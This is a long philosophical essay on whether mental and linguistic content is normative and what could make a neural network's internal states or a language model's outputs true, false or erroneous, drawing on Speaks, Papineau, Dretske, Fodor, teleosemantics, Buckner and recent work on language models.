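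In *The Normativity of Content and 'the Frege Point'*, Speaks (2009) argues that if content itself is normative, then every state with content should be correct or incorrect because of that content. His example is a daydream he often has in South Bend, that it is a warm, sunny day with no snow on the ground. It's implausible that this daydream is correct in some situations and incorrect in others. Perhaps he shouldn't daydream during a visiting speaker's talk, but that is so whatever he daydreams about. The same goes for wondering whether something is possible, or assuming it for the sake of argument.

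A normativist could reply that daydreams and beliefs have different kinds of content. But Speaks might have daydreamed as a boy that he would one day write a paper about the normativity of content, and might now believe that he has written one. We would say that his daydream had come true, and the simplest explanation is that he now believes the same thing he once daydreamed.

What a norm requires can depend on content without the norm coming from that content. This answers another possible reply, that what Ebenezer ought to believe does depend on content, since believing that grass is green and believing that grass is red are correct under different conditions. A rule against loading more than 500 kilograms into a lift also permits some loads and forbids others because of their weight, but this doesn't make weight normative.

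When a language model processes the sentence "Suppose Paris were in Spain", its activations may well represent Paris as being in Spain, and there is nothing wrong with that. A researcher who says only that the model represents this, not that it believes it, is not committed to any prescription, even if Boghossian is right about belief.

Boghossian thinks that naturalists have the most reason to give belief priority over other attitudes. Theories such as Dretske's and Fodor's try to explain what an internal symbol means by describing conditions under which the system would believe it if and only if it were true. No other attitude would work, since there are no conditions under which people want only what is already the case. But these theories need only a reliable connection between belief and truth, so giving belief priority doesn't introduce an "ought" unless belief is already normative.

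### Is it always wrong to believe something false?

Speaks finds it hard to dismiss the impression that someone with a false belief has gone wrong in some way. But he isn't sure how far to trust this impression, since it may only reflect what people ought to believe if they want the truth.

Papineau thinks that is all it reflects, apart from cases where we have some other reason to value truth. Doctors have a moral duty to find out how to cure diseases, and Papineau himself wants accurate information about Tottenham Hotspur's fixtures. These are ordinary moral and personal reasons. We don't need a special norm of belief to explain them, just as we don't need a special norm of driving to explain why we ought to drive carefully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske similarly holds that it is essential to a belief that its content is true or false, but that any value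 truth has comes from elsewhere.

If this is right, there should be nothing wrong with some false beliefs, and Papineau accepts this. His example is a false belief about the number of blades of grass on his lawn, which nobody will ever act on or hear about. A more difficult case is John, whose family is prone to an untreatable cancer. John has the cancer but feels well, so he doesn't get tested and goes on believing that he is healthy. We would call his belief unjustified. Papineau compares this with calling a chess move the best one when you don't care about winning and a win would badly upset your opponent. It is still the best move, but it doesn't follow that you ought to make it.

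A normativist can say that John has broken the truth norm but that avoiding distress matters more. Papineau asks how much distress it would take to outweigh the wrong of believing something false, once we ignore all the usual reasons for wanting the truth. The question does sound strange, but that doesn't prove that there is no such wrong. People also find it hard to say how much kindness outweighs a given amount of dishonesty, and few conclude that dishonesty isn't wrong.

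Infants and animals pose another difficulty for normativists. In his contribution to Papineau and Tanney, Papineau observes that infants and animals seem to have beliefs although they don't follow norms of judgement. Normativists can answer that a norm may apply to someone who is unaware of it, just as a tourist can break a local law without knowing about it. But the tourist could learn the law and obey it, whereas an infant can't yet learn a norm of judgement and follow it, and a network with fixed weights may never be able to.

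One way to avoid this problem is to apply the "ought" to the belief, not the believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this idea to Jarvis, who compares beliefs to maps. A map that shows a bridge where there isn't one is not as it ought to be, even though maps can't obey or disobey. Since the "ought" isn't addressed to an agent, it doesn't matter whether anyone can comply with it. *Doxastic Normativity* objects that an "ought" of this kind is empty, because satisfying it isn't something anyone does.

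The objection is fair if an "ought" has to tell someone what to do. But the map is still a bad map, and a network's state could likewise be a bad representation of a cow. Jarvis's proposal suits networks better than Boghossian's because it doesn't require them to be able to obey a norm. But it gives us a standard of success, not a prescription. It also assumes that the purpose of beliefs is to represent the world. A mapmaker's intentions can explain what a map is for, but the purpose of a state that nobody designed would need some other explanation.

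### Predicating, believing and asserting

When people say that content forbids falsehood, they may mean that one ought not to predicate something falsely, or believe it falsely, or assert it falsely. These acts are easy to confuse because an honest person who makes a mistake often does all three. For example, she looks at a red tomato in bad light, thinks it is green and says so. In other cases, a person does only one or two of them. Suppose each of the following people has a red tomato in front of them, and the sentence is "This tomato is green".

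| Case | Predicates "green" falsely | Believes a falsehood | Asserts a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who is mistaken and says so | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who is mistaken and keeps quiet | Yes, in thought | Yes | No |
| A liar who knows it is red | Yes | No | Yes |
| An actor who has this line in a play | Yes | No | No |

The last row depends on the distinction between predicating and asserting, which Speaks takes from Peter Geach. If I say "If this tomato is green, it isn't ripe", I predicate "green" of the tomato without asserting that it is green. The actor also predicates it without asserting it.

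A liar's sentence has its usual content, or it couldn't deceive anyone. He probably ought not to lie, but that obligation comes from honesty, and misleading someone with a nod would be just as dishonest. Boghossian agrees that meaning does not forbid a liar to assert what is false.

Many philosophers think that assertion is governed by a rule. They disagree about whether one may assert only what one knows, what one believes, what one has good reason to believe or what is true, but they often regard the rule as part of what assertion is, as the rules of chess are part of chess. If they are right, a liar who asserts a falsehood breaks the rule. But an actor who speaks the same sentence on stage, with the same content, doesn't break it, so the rule must come from the act of asserting and not from the content.

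A language model can be in the actor's position. Suppose a user asks it to play a sailor who thinks that the earth is flat, and it writes "Sail too far west and you will fall off the edge". The sentence is false, but its words have their usual meanings, since otherwise the user could not follow the story. The model has done what the user wanted, and it would have done worse if the sailor had explained that the earth is round. If the user then stopped the game and asked whether ships can really fall off the edge, and the model answered "yes", we would call that a mistake, even though the content is the same as the sailor's.

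Williams and Bayne (2024) note in *Chatting with Bots* that researchers worry about models that "confabulate", or present falsehoods as facts, but worry less about false sentences in a story someone has asked for. Researchers seem to assume that only some of a model's outputs present things as facts, as assertions do.

### Do language models assert anything?

The answer depends partly on what an assertion is. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sorts theories of assertion into four kinds, which define it by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments it brings. Language models do well on theories based on effects, since people learn things from what the models write. They also do fairly well on theories based on commitments. Williams and Bayne point out that chatbots will defend what they have written, explain it, and take it back if someone shows that it is unsupported. Language models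 do less well on theories that require an assertion to be caused by an intention, or to come from a speaker capable of belief.

Williams and Bayne discuss a proposal by Butlin and Viebahn, who think that something can make assertions only if people can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion. This requires that people keep track of its credibility, that it is sensitive to their doing so, and that losing credibility is bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn grant that some chatbots might meet the first two requirements, but they see little reason to think that the chatbots of the time were conscious or cared about anything, so losing credibility would not be bad for them. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints, which people make by pressing a button when a reading is inaccurate. The thermometer responds to criticism, but pressing the button doesn't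 punish it, and its readings are not assertions.

If a chatbot is like this thermometer, it can't break a rule against false assertion, but perhaps someone else can break the rule through it. Nickel compares machines to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to a shop to buy flour. She speaks, but her father is responsible for the request. Williams and Bayne object that in such cases someone is normally clearly responsible, as the father is here. This is much less clear with a chatbot, since neither the developer nor the user has usually decided what it will say. Williams and Bayne prefer to call its outputs "proto-assertions", an intermediate category based on how the ability to assert develops.

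*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) doubts that it matters much whether we call the outputs "quasi-assertions" because no intention lies behind them, since people might still learn from them as they do from assertions. An announcement over an airport loudspeaker can be just as informative when a computer makes it. But the label matters when we ask who has an obligation. A passenger who misses a flight because the computer announced the wrong gate will complain to the airport or the airline, not the computer.

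A more radical view is that a model's outputs don't mean anything, so they can't be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take this view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* because they think literal meaning requires intentions that language models can't have.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this because she thinks she sees an animal, but it is a baseball bat. Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to be talking about sports equipment. She still seems to have said something false, so what she meant must depend on her intention and not on how others reasonably understood her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this holds for all words, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages, and something about the speaker has to settle which one she is using. She needn't think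 about it consciously. It's enough that her concept of the animal, rather than of the equipment, explains why she said "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models lack even this. Developers train models to predict the next fragment of text, and models process these fragments, which often aren't words, as numerical codes. The two also claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about. Finally, they imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and give the same outputs. On their view, we treat the outputs as meaningful by pretending that a competent speaker produced them, and we can learn a great deal this way.

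The claim about "bat" is true only of the code the model starts with. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that the model then repeatedly combines the code for each word with information from the words around it, so "bank" receives different codes in texts about rivers and texts about money. Something inside the model could therefore distinguish the two kinds of bat, as Sita's concepts do, although this doesn't show that the model has intentions.

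Grindrod also questions whether a model needs such mental states for its words to have meanings. He thinks we should distinguish how thoughts get their contents from how words get their meanings. A word in use today already belongs to a language, and its meaning depends on that language. He applies two theories of linguistic meaning to language models, Gareth Evans's account of names and Ruth Millikan's account of language, and concludes that models can use words meaningfully even if they have no thoughts. On Evans's account, models still can't do some things, such as help establish whom a name refers to.

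Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject similar views because they think a speaker can take over the meaning of a word from others only by intending to. They cite Kripke's remark that if he hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark, he no longer uses it to refer to the emperor. But this example shows only that intending to use a word in a new way can break the connection with its old meaning. It doesn't show that a speaker who has no such intention needs a further one to keep the connection, and a language model presumably doesn't intend to use the word in a new way.

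If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model that outputs "This tomato is green" when shown a red one has not said anything, so it has not said anything false. But a user who believes the output has a false belief, and if she tells someone else that the tomato is green, she makes a false assertion.

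## Can causes and training history settle what a network's state is about?

Rules about belief and assertion apply to states and sentences that already have contents. Naturalists think that causes and history can give a state its content in the first place, without any "ought". The simplest version of their view, which Fred Dretske made prominent in 1981, is that a state is about whatever it carries information about.

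### Counting a network's errors

In this invented example, a researcher shows a network 1,000 photographs and records when one of its internal states becomes active. It does so for 95 of 100 horses, 20 of 100 cows at night and none of the 800 other pictures. The number of errors depends on what the state means:

| If the state means | False alarms | Misses | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 20 | 5 | 25 |
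| Horse or cow at night | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Whatever sets it off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who wanted the interpretation with the fewest errors would have to choose the last one, under which the network could never make an error. This is the most extreme form of the disjunction problem.

Leaving that interpretation out doesn't help much. "Horse" then has 25 errors and "horse or cow at night" has 85, but "horse" does better only because the table counts misses. Someone who keeps quiet when a cow goes past hasn't said anything false. If the same is true of the state when it fails to activate, only false alarms are errors, and the disjunction has none while "horse" has 20. Even if misses count, a different disjunction can do better than "horse". If the 20 cows were the only ones standing side-on, "horse, or cow standing side-on at night" would have five errors. A content scores better the more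 closely it matches what the state does, and a perfect score leaves no room for mistakes. So correlation alone can't select a content that allows error.

Large networks make this worse in practice. Landau and Keren report a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that larger models have more possible chance correlations between their activations and any property a researcher is looking for.

*A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) describes two ways Dretske tried to deal with this problem. Dretske's early theory says that a state N indicates a condition F only if F always holds when N is active, so that P(F|N) = 1. The horse state doesn't indicate horses in this sense, because horses caused only 95 of its 115 activations. But Dretske counted only what happened while the system was learning. If the system met no cows at night during that period, the state may have indicated horses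 perfectly, and if a cow at night activates it later, that is an error.

Buckner objects that this isn't how learning works. People make mistakes while they are learning, and they go on learning for decades, so there is no clear date after which mistakes begin to count. The lack of a clear date is less of a problem for a network, since its developers eventually stop changing its weights. But the point about mistakes during learning has more force, because training works by correcting errors, and a network that never made any would have had nothing to learn.

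Dretske's later theory requires F to hold only most of the time. This makes mistakes during learning possible, but it also means the state indicates many things to some degree. In Buckner's example, a bird's feeding movements depend on a state that correlates with houseflies, flies in general, prey, and small dark moving specks. Dretske hoped to choose between these by asking which correlation had caused learning to give the state control of feeding. But all four came with some chance of a meal, and learning responded only to that chance.

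### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor wanted to solve the disjunction problem without appealing to learning or evolution. He noticed that in an example like ours, one causal link depends on the other. Cows at night activate the state only because horses do, since the network confuses them with horses, which they resemble. If horses stopped activating the state, cows at night would stop too, but horses could still activate it if cows at night did not. Fodor proposes that a state means the thing whose link to it is needed for the other links but doesn't depend on them.

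The proposal involves no norms, and a researcher could try it out on a network. She could retrain the network to ignore cows at night and see whether it still responded to horses. Then she could go back to the original network, retrain it to ignore horses, and see whether it still responded to cows at night.

The main difficulty is that the state's link with horses seems to depend on its link with a pattern in the photograph. A horse activates the state only through that pattern. If the pattern stopped activating the state, horses would stop activating it too, but if horses came to look different, the old pattern would still activate it. By Fodor's rule, the state then means the pattern, and the network made no error when the cow produced that pattern. Fodor's answer was that a horse can be detected in indefinitely many ways, so the link with horses does not depend on any particular pattern.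 That is plausible for people, who can recognise a horse from its smell or from a friend's remark. It is less convincing for a network with fixed weights that receives only photographs, because a definite, though enormously complicated, set of pixel arrays activates its state.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever imagine a network that has learned to blink at pictures of stop signs. They describe research showing that a few bits of coloured tape, or changes too faint for people to see, can make such image classifiers fail badly. We call these failures misclassifications, but if the network was detecting some structural property of photographs that happened to go with stop signs in the training set, it may have detected that property correctly every time.

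Fodor also doesn't explain why one link should depend on the other. In people, the natural explanation is that we use "horse" to talk about horses and apply it to cows only by mistake, but this assumes the meaning he set out to account for.

### What a state is for

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and David Papineau, in different ways, explain error in terms of function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. On the usual account, this is because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood, which explains why there are hearts now. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise didn't help anyone survive, so making it is not a function of the heart.

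In the same way, a state can be for detecting horses even when a cow sets it off. It misrepresents when it fails to do what selection favoured it for doing. Philosophers call theories of this kind teleosemantics. Wentworth and Petersen apply the idea to networks in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. They argue that if training optimised a pattern of activation to appear exactly when there are horses, the pattern represents horses, even if the optimisation was imperfect and the pattern sometimes appears when there are none.

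Natural selection works on populations, in which creatures with better hearts leave more descendants, whereas gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, works on a single network. It calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, then shifts all the weights slightly to lower it. Nothing reproduces, and no rival states die out. But the theory mainly requires an explanation of why a state is there in terms of what it did earlier, and training can provide one. Suppose the horse state's responses to horses lowered the error during training, while its occasional responses to cows at night raised it. Training then strengthened the state because it responded to horses, despite its responses to cows, so the 20 false alarms are errors even though training never got rid of them.

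Nicholas Shea's version of the theory suits networks best, because it doesn't require biological evolution. According to Landau and Keren, Shea thinks learning and design can also give a state a function, as long as the state has come to play a stable part in the system's success.

One reader who commented on Wentworth and Petersen's post doubted that single parts of a network have functions. A network could recognise objects perfectly with components that respond to "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Another reader pointed out that selection applies to the network as a whole, so a poor cat detector may do no harm if something later in the network corrects its errors. Gradient descent adjusts each weight separately, which evolution can't do with the parts of an animal. But the best adjustment for one weight depends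 on all the others, and training may have kept a component only because it cancels out another's errors. So a researcher can't assume that a state has its own function just because she has found a good label for it.

### Predicting words and telling the truth

A language model's first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, rewards it for predicting the next word in texts that people have written. Suppose, to invent another example, that 70 per cent of the training sentences beginning "A goldfish can remember things for" continue with "three seconds" and the rest with "months". The second answer is the true one. If the model gives "three" a probability of q and "months" the remaining 1 − q, its average error on the usual measure is

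−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest, at about 0.61, when q is 0.7. A model that favoured the truth and gave "three" a probability of only 0.1 would have an average error of about 1.64. Training would push it back towards the popular mistake.

If training gave the model's states the function of predicting text, then a model that repeats the falsehood about goldfish hasn't malfunctioned. Petersen makes this point about sentences such as "Santa exists". We call such an output a hallucination, he says, but the model seems to be predicting well "by its own lights". Its mistake would be like one in Wikipedia, which misrepresents the world only because we read it as describing the world.

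A pretrained model might still have a state that is about goldfish. People's sentences about goldfish depend partly on what goldfish are like, and a model that could tell well-informed writers from careless ones would predict both better. Tracking the facts might therefore help the model predict text, and training might have selected a state because it tracks them. But the same model may also have a state that tracks what people commonly say, and the output about three seconds could be a success for that state.

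*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) tries to show in more detail how a model trained only on text could have states about things outside it. The title adapts Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem", which he illustrated by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every unfamiliar symbol is defined only by more symbols. A language model processes lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of symbols, but seems equally unable to connect them to anything outside the model.

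Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding, and argue that most of them only connect representations with other representations. For example, linking the word "football" with images of kicking doesn't explain what makes the images about kicking. Explaining that requires referential grounding, which connects a representation with the thing it is about. They think referential grounding requires both that the state carry information about the thing and that the system have the right history of selection or learning. The information may reach the system indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have heard or read about it, and a language model could get information about it in the same way.

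Resemblance between a network's states and things in the world can also help settle what those states are about. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their numerical codes and found that it could produce good codes for colour words it hadn't been shown. So its representations of colours seem to be arranged much as colours are. But it is easy to find some mapping between any two sets of things, so a match in structure doesn't by itself settle what either set is about.

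The selection requirement is the harder one for a language model to meet. In their later Brains Blog summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into a useful chatbot. When this training rewards accurate answers, success depends on how things are in the world. States that carry information about goldfish survive because the information helps the model answer correctly, and a false answer is a failure. They claim less for pretraining, but think it may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where a model predicts legal moves better if it keeps track of the pieces.

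The reward depends on who or what judges the answers. A program that checks a model's arithmetic rewards correct answers, while human raters reward what they believe or like to hear. Raters who all think that goldfish forget everything after three seconds will reward the wrong answer as reliably as pretraining does. A state that tracks what raters will accept could then be doing exactly what training selected it for. When raters are usually right, training will favour a state that tracks the facts and a state that tracks the raters' opinions almost equally.

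Cojocariu agrees that referential grounding is what matters, but argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (2026) that the problem is unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what a model gains from referential grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately say nothing about whether models understand. Their theory would still matter to anyone asking whether a network's state can be false, since the network doesn't seem to need to understand the state for it to be false.

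A reader of the blog post objected that an ordinary industrial controller also has internal states that people have adjusted until they guide its behaviour well. Human judgement decides what counts as success in both cases, so the reader asked why it doesn't also settle what the states are about. The objection seems to describe the selection process fairly, but it is not a strong one. Dog breeders decide which dogs succeed, but a sheepdog's ability to spot a straying sheep is still a fact about the dog. If the controller's states also represent something, the theory may simply have to accept that.

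### What "high risk" means to a credit-scoring network

Cappelen and Dever examine a case in which the training is simpler and people have supplied the right answers. Their invented network, SmartCredit, receives a long list of facts about a loan applicant. Part of its output classifies the applicant as high or low risk, and it classifies one applicant, Lucie, as high risk. They ask what makes this output about being high risk.

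Cappelen and Dever model their view on Kripke's account of names. Parents name a baby Richard Feynman, other people pick up the name, and someone who knows almost nothing about Feynman can use it to refer to him because it was passed down from that naming. SmartCredit has never taken part in a naming and has no intentions about words. But its programmers trained it on past cases that they had labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and adjusted its weights whenever its output didn't match the label. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this training connected its output with the property of being high risk, as a naming ceremony connects a name with a baby.

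But suppose the programmer mislabels three people, A, B and C, as high risk. Did she train SmartCredit to detect high risk, or to detect being either high risk or one of A, B and C? The disjunction seems to be what the cases with that label really have in common. We can say that the network detects high risk because that is what the programmer intended, but her intention already has content. Relying on it is acceptable if we only want to know how networks get their contents. It doesn't help to explain content in general, because we would still have to explain how her intention got its content.

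The programmer's choice of error measure may also make a difference. SmartCredit gives probabilities, and there are several ways to score them. The Brier score squares the difference between the probability and the right answer, while log-loss takes the negative logarithm of the probability SmartCredit gave the right answer. Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes much more severely. If someone really is high risk and SmartCredit lowers its probability of high risk from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty grows by less than 2 per cent, but the log-loss penalty grows by half.

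Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit often makes confident mistakes about people who speculate in bitcoin. On one possible theory, its output means the simplest property that reliably gives it a low Brier score, and on another, the simplest property that reliably gives it a low log-loss. They suppose that the output means "high risk" on the first theory and "bitcoin speculator, or high risk non-speculator" on the second. The second result is plausible only if most of the confident mistakes are about safe speculators whom SmartCredit calls high risk, because the disjunction makes those verdicts correct but makes every confident "low risk" verdict about a speculator an error.

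They suggest choosing whichever of these theories gives us, the interpreters, the most knowledge. Which theory does so can depend on what the bank will do. If the bank never lends to speculators, it learns more about Lucie, who isn't a speculator, by reading the output as "high risk". If it does lend to them, the disjunctive reading has some advantages.

This solution seems to give up part of what naturalists wanted. It implies that the bank could change what SmartCredit's output means by changing its lending policy, without any change to the network or its training. It also depends on a principle about which theory to prefer. The principle applies to interpreters, not to SmartCredit or its programmers, but interpreters were supposed to be able to settle the choice from training history alone.

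### When history doesn't decide

Even a full history may not determine what a state is for. Frogs snap at flies, but also at small pellets that researchers put in front of them. Where frogs evolved, nearly everything small, dark and moving was a fly. So evolution could have favoured the state that triggers snapping for detecting flies or for detecting small dark moving things, and frogs would have eaten the same things either way. Fodor made this objection to function theories.

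Function theorists disagree about how to reply. Millikan looks at the parts of the frog that use the state. Snapping and swallowing help the frog only if there is food, so the state means something like "frog food", and snapping at a pellet is a mistake. Neander looks at what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to, which is something small, dark and moving. On her view, the frog's visual state is accurate even though the pellet isn't food.

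The same choice comes up for the horse state if every horse in the training photographs stood on grass. A detector of horses and a detector of horses on grass would then have lowered the training error equally well. Landau and Keren follow Shea in emphasising what the rest of the system does with a state, which can help. Wentworth and Petersen's example is a network that removes noise from images. If a noisy picture of a cow at night activates the network's horse state and it draws a horse, then later parts of the network are treating the cow as a horse. "Horse" explains the drawing better than "horse or cow at night". But the drawing may not distinguish a horse from something that only has the outline of one. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think a network's contents might be partly or wholly alien, because it may track something useful that people have no concept of.

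One can accept some indeterminacy. Perhaps nothing settles whether the frog's state means "fly" or "small dark moving thing", just as nothing settles exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. The frog can still be wrong, for instance if its visual system misfires when nothing is there. But the pellet was meant to be the standard example of an error, and it is an error only if the state means "fly".

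The theory also has trouble with things that have no history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact duplicate of himself, called Swampman. Swampman would talk as Davidson does, but evolution and learning would have played no part in producing him, so on this theory his states would have no functions and no contents. Many people find this absurd. According to Landau and Keren, Shea replies that Swampman would start without settled contents but acquire them as he dealt with his surroundings and learned from the results.

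The neural-network equivalent of Swampman would be a network whose random starting weights happened to match those of a trained model. This is extremely unlikely, but more realistic cases also raise questions about history. Cappelen and Dever describe a program that learns to recognise ducks in Oslo and is then emailed to Austin. The copy has had no training of its own. A function theorist can reasonably say that it inherits its functions, as a new heart does, since what the original did in training explains why the copy is the way it is. Cappelen and Dever also imagine turning a detector of Pacific black ducks into a detector of eider ducks by adjusting its weights to fit a written description. The new detector has never learned from an eider. A theory that counts only training would have trouble accounting for its new function, whereas Shea's could say that the function came from design.

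Wu argues more generally, in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), that teleosemantics and its main rivals explain what a state represents only by assuming a system already organised to use states as representations. Dretske's learning period, for example, assumes a system that can already put an indicator to use. This may show that nobody has explained how representation began, but, as Wu recognises, what makes a state about horses and not cows is a different question. Wu also sets a stricter condition on misrepresentation than function theorists do. The failure must register as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only with an outside observer. The horse state may not meet that condition once training has ended, because nothing in the network has to respond to the fact that the cow wasn't a horse.

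### Looking at where learning is going

Buckner's own theory bases content on the system's ability to notice its errors. Roughly, a state means whatever it would come to track better and better if the system kept learning by correcting its failed predictions in its present environment, rather than whatever it has responded to so far.

Suppose an animal's duck state becomes active when it sees a plastic decoy. From earlier learning, the animal expects quacking and feathers. When it finds neither, it changes what the state responds to, perhaps by giving more importance to quacking and less to shape. If changes like this would eventually make the state track ducks, then the state already means "duck", and its response to the decoy was an error. The animal doesn't have to know where its learning is going, or even that the thing was a decoy. It only compares what it expected with what it saw and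 heard. This answers the objection that the theory explains error by assuming we already know the right content. The theory also doesn't count every revision as an improvement, since a bad one will lead to more failed predictions and further changes.

Buckner thinks frogs that never stop snapping at pellets have no content of this kind, though they may have a simpler kind. His motto is "fool me once, shame on you; fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents". This is a good answer to the frog problem because it bases the content we ascribe to the frog's states on a real limit in the frog's abilities.

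The theory's implications for networks are less clear. Pretraining is the sort of learning Buckner has in mind, since the model makes predictions and is adjusted according to how accurate they are. But the model predicts text. If more training would make its goldfish state better at predicting what people write about goldfish, the state could mean what people write about goldfish, and the popular falsehood would again not be an error. Many models' weights also stay fixed after training. Showing such a model any number of cows at night won't improve its horse state, which makes it look rather like the frog. Buckner could reply that the state means what it would come to track if training resumed, but its meaning may then depend on which kind of training a developer chooses.

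Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting itself after training. It might become better than doctors at recognising cancer, or it might settle on a different category that makes more medical sense. If the second outcome was likely from the start, Buckner's theory seems to imply that the detector's early reports were not about cancer, although everyone who used them thought they were.

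The theory also doesn't avoid functions entirely. Buckner's full definition refers to what "properly functioning" error correction would make likely. We need this condition because a damaged learning system could be learning to track anything. But something has to determine which way of learning is proper, and the obvious candidate is the system's history.

### Can researchers do without errors?

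Wentworth and Petersen wrote for interpretability researchers, who study what the internal parts of networks do. Many interpretability methods search for an activation pattern that appears when, and only when, some concept is involved. This search can go wrong if the network makes mistakes. The pattern that really represents horses will sometimes appear without a horse, so it will seem to the researcher to stand for a mix of different things. Wentworth and Petersen conclude that researchers need an account of error, which correlations in the finished network can't provide. On the function theory, researchers should look at what training optimised the pattern for. Wentworth thinks this theory shows that the problem can be dealt with, but he doesn't insist that it is the right one.

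One reader who commented on the post argued that researchers don't need this, because whether a response to a cow counts as a mistake makes no difference if they can predict what the network will do as a result. That might be right if researchers had a complete description of what triggers a state and what it causes, but they never do. They use the label "horse" to predict how the network will behave in cases they haven't tried, so it helps to know whether the response to cows at night is likely to survive further training. They can also use the label to predict what the network will do with the cow, such as turn it into a horse.

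A rival proposal in the comments explains error without mentioning selection. On this proposal, a horse state triggered by a cow at night is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions. If an observer about to see the animal by torchlight confidently expects a horse but sees a cow, she was wrong. If she gives even odds to brown fur and to black and white patches, perhaps her state just meant "horse or cow at night". The commenter wanted perceptions to be right or wrong even about things that never mattered to anyone's survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet. When another commenter wrote that beliefs are only ever about future observations, Wentworth said that this was much closer to his own view, and that he and Petersen sometimes argue about it.

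The proposal gives sensible results and something researchers can test. But a prediction also has content. We can say that the observer expected a horse, rather than "a horse or a cow", only if something has already settled what her expectation was about. The regress might stop at predictions that the system itself can compare with its next input, as in Buckner's theory. For a language model, those are predictions of the next word, and a model that outputs the claim that goldfish remember things for three seconds predicts the next word well. Calling that output false requires a prediction about goldfish, and therefore an account of what makes a state of the model about them.

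Another commenter suggested that functions might depend on future selection. Suppose none of my ancestors ever saw a cow at night. Past selection then gives no reason to say that my horse detector malfunctions when it responds to one. But if a friend tells me "That was a cow; you can tell from the horns" and I stop making the mistake, we could call my earlier response a malfunction because it was about to disappear. This proposal has the same drawback as Buckner's theory when developers control the training. If they decided next week to reward the network for treating cows at night as horses, it would have been correct to treat one as a horse today.

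### A standard without a duty

Suppose one of these theories works, and a state that training selected for detecting horses responds to a cow. The state has failed to perform its function. A heart that stops has also failed to perform its function, but it hasn't violated a duty. Papineau's point that biological functions set a standard without prescribing anything seems to apply to the network's state too.

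Many naturalists think a theory of content only has to explain how states can be wrong, and that a history of selection is enough for that. Neander calls what functions provide "descriptive normativity", and Coelho Mollo and Millière use her phrase for the kind of normativity they think meaning involves. Petersen also calls the possibility of error normativity, and says that a function introduces it by setting a standard. If this is all he means by the word, he can agree that content is normative without agreeing that anyone ought to do anything.

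Normativists can instead conclude that if functions provide only a standard, they leave out what was special about content. One commenter remarked that a failing heart seems "wrong" in a different sense from a false mathematical statement. A mechanism can also work well and still produce falsehoods. A rabbit that runs whenever it hears a rustle will nearly always run when there is no fox, but it will outlive rabbits that wait to make sure, so its alarm seems to be working well.

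Millikan has an answer to the last point. The alarm helps the rabbit in the way evolution selected it to only when there is a fox, so the alarm means "fox" and is false whenever there is no fox, even if it is sensible for a rabbit to be nervous. This separates being false from working badly, but it also weakens the comparison with the heart, because a fault in the rabbit is no longer what makes the alarm false. The remark about mathematics is harder to answer, because numbers never affected our ancestors' survival in the way that foxes affect the survival of rabbits.

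A normativist might object instead that "function" and "supposed to" are already normative words, so the theory assumes an "ought" without explaining it. Kripke's point that malfunctioning is not a physical property suggests something similar. But the naturalist can say everything she needs to without those words. Training strengthened this state because it responded to horses, and now it has responded to a cow. If the normativist thinks this describes only a departure from the past, and that calling it an error adds something, he has to say what. If he says that the state ought not to have responded to the cow, the naturalist will deny that this is part of what she means by "error".

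Everyone can accept that a network's errors can matter morally. If SmartCredit classifies Lucie as high risk when she isn't, the bank may well owe her another look at her application. It would owe her the same if a programmer had labelled hundreds of safe borrowers like her as high risk, and SmartCredit had therefore done exactly what its training selected it to do.

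## Does treating a network as a believer require a standard of rationality?

Long before people knew anything about neurons or natural selection, they ascribed beliefs to one another based on what others said and did. Interpretationism, a theory based on this practice, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them to it, on the assumption that it is roughly rational, explains its behaviour well.

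Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge explanations that appeal to beliefs and desires by how accurate their predictions are, how many circumstances they cover, and how easy they are to work out. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts nothing beyond the fall, since nothing else shows when the apple has that desire. If a woman buys coffee because she wants some, we can predict that she won't want more after three cups and may want some again tomorrow. Atomic physics would predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation. By these criteria, the woman has desires and the apple doesn't.

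People can be wrong about which explanations are good. Someone who chatted for an hour with ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, might have thought it had beliefs. But treating ELIZA as a table of stock replies predicts its mistakes better than attributing beliefs to it does.

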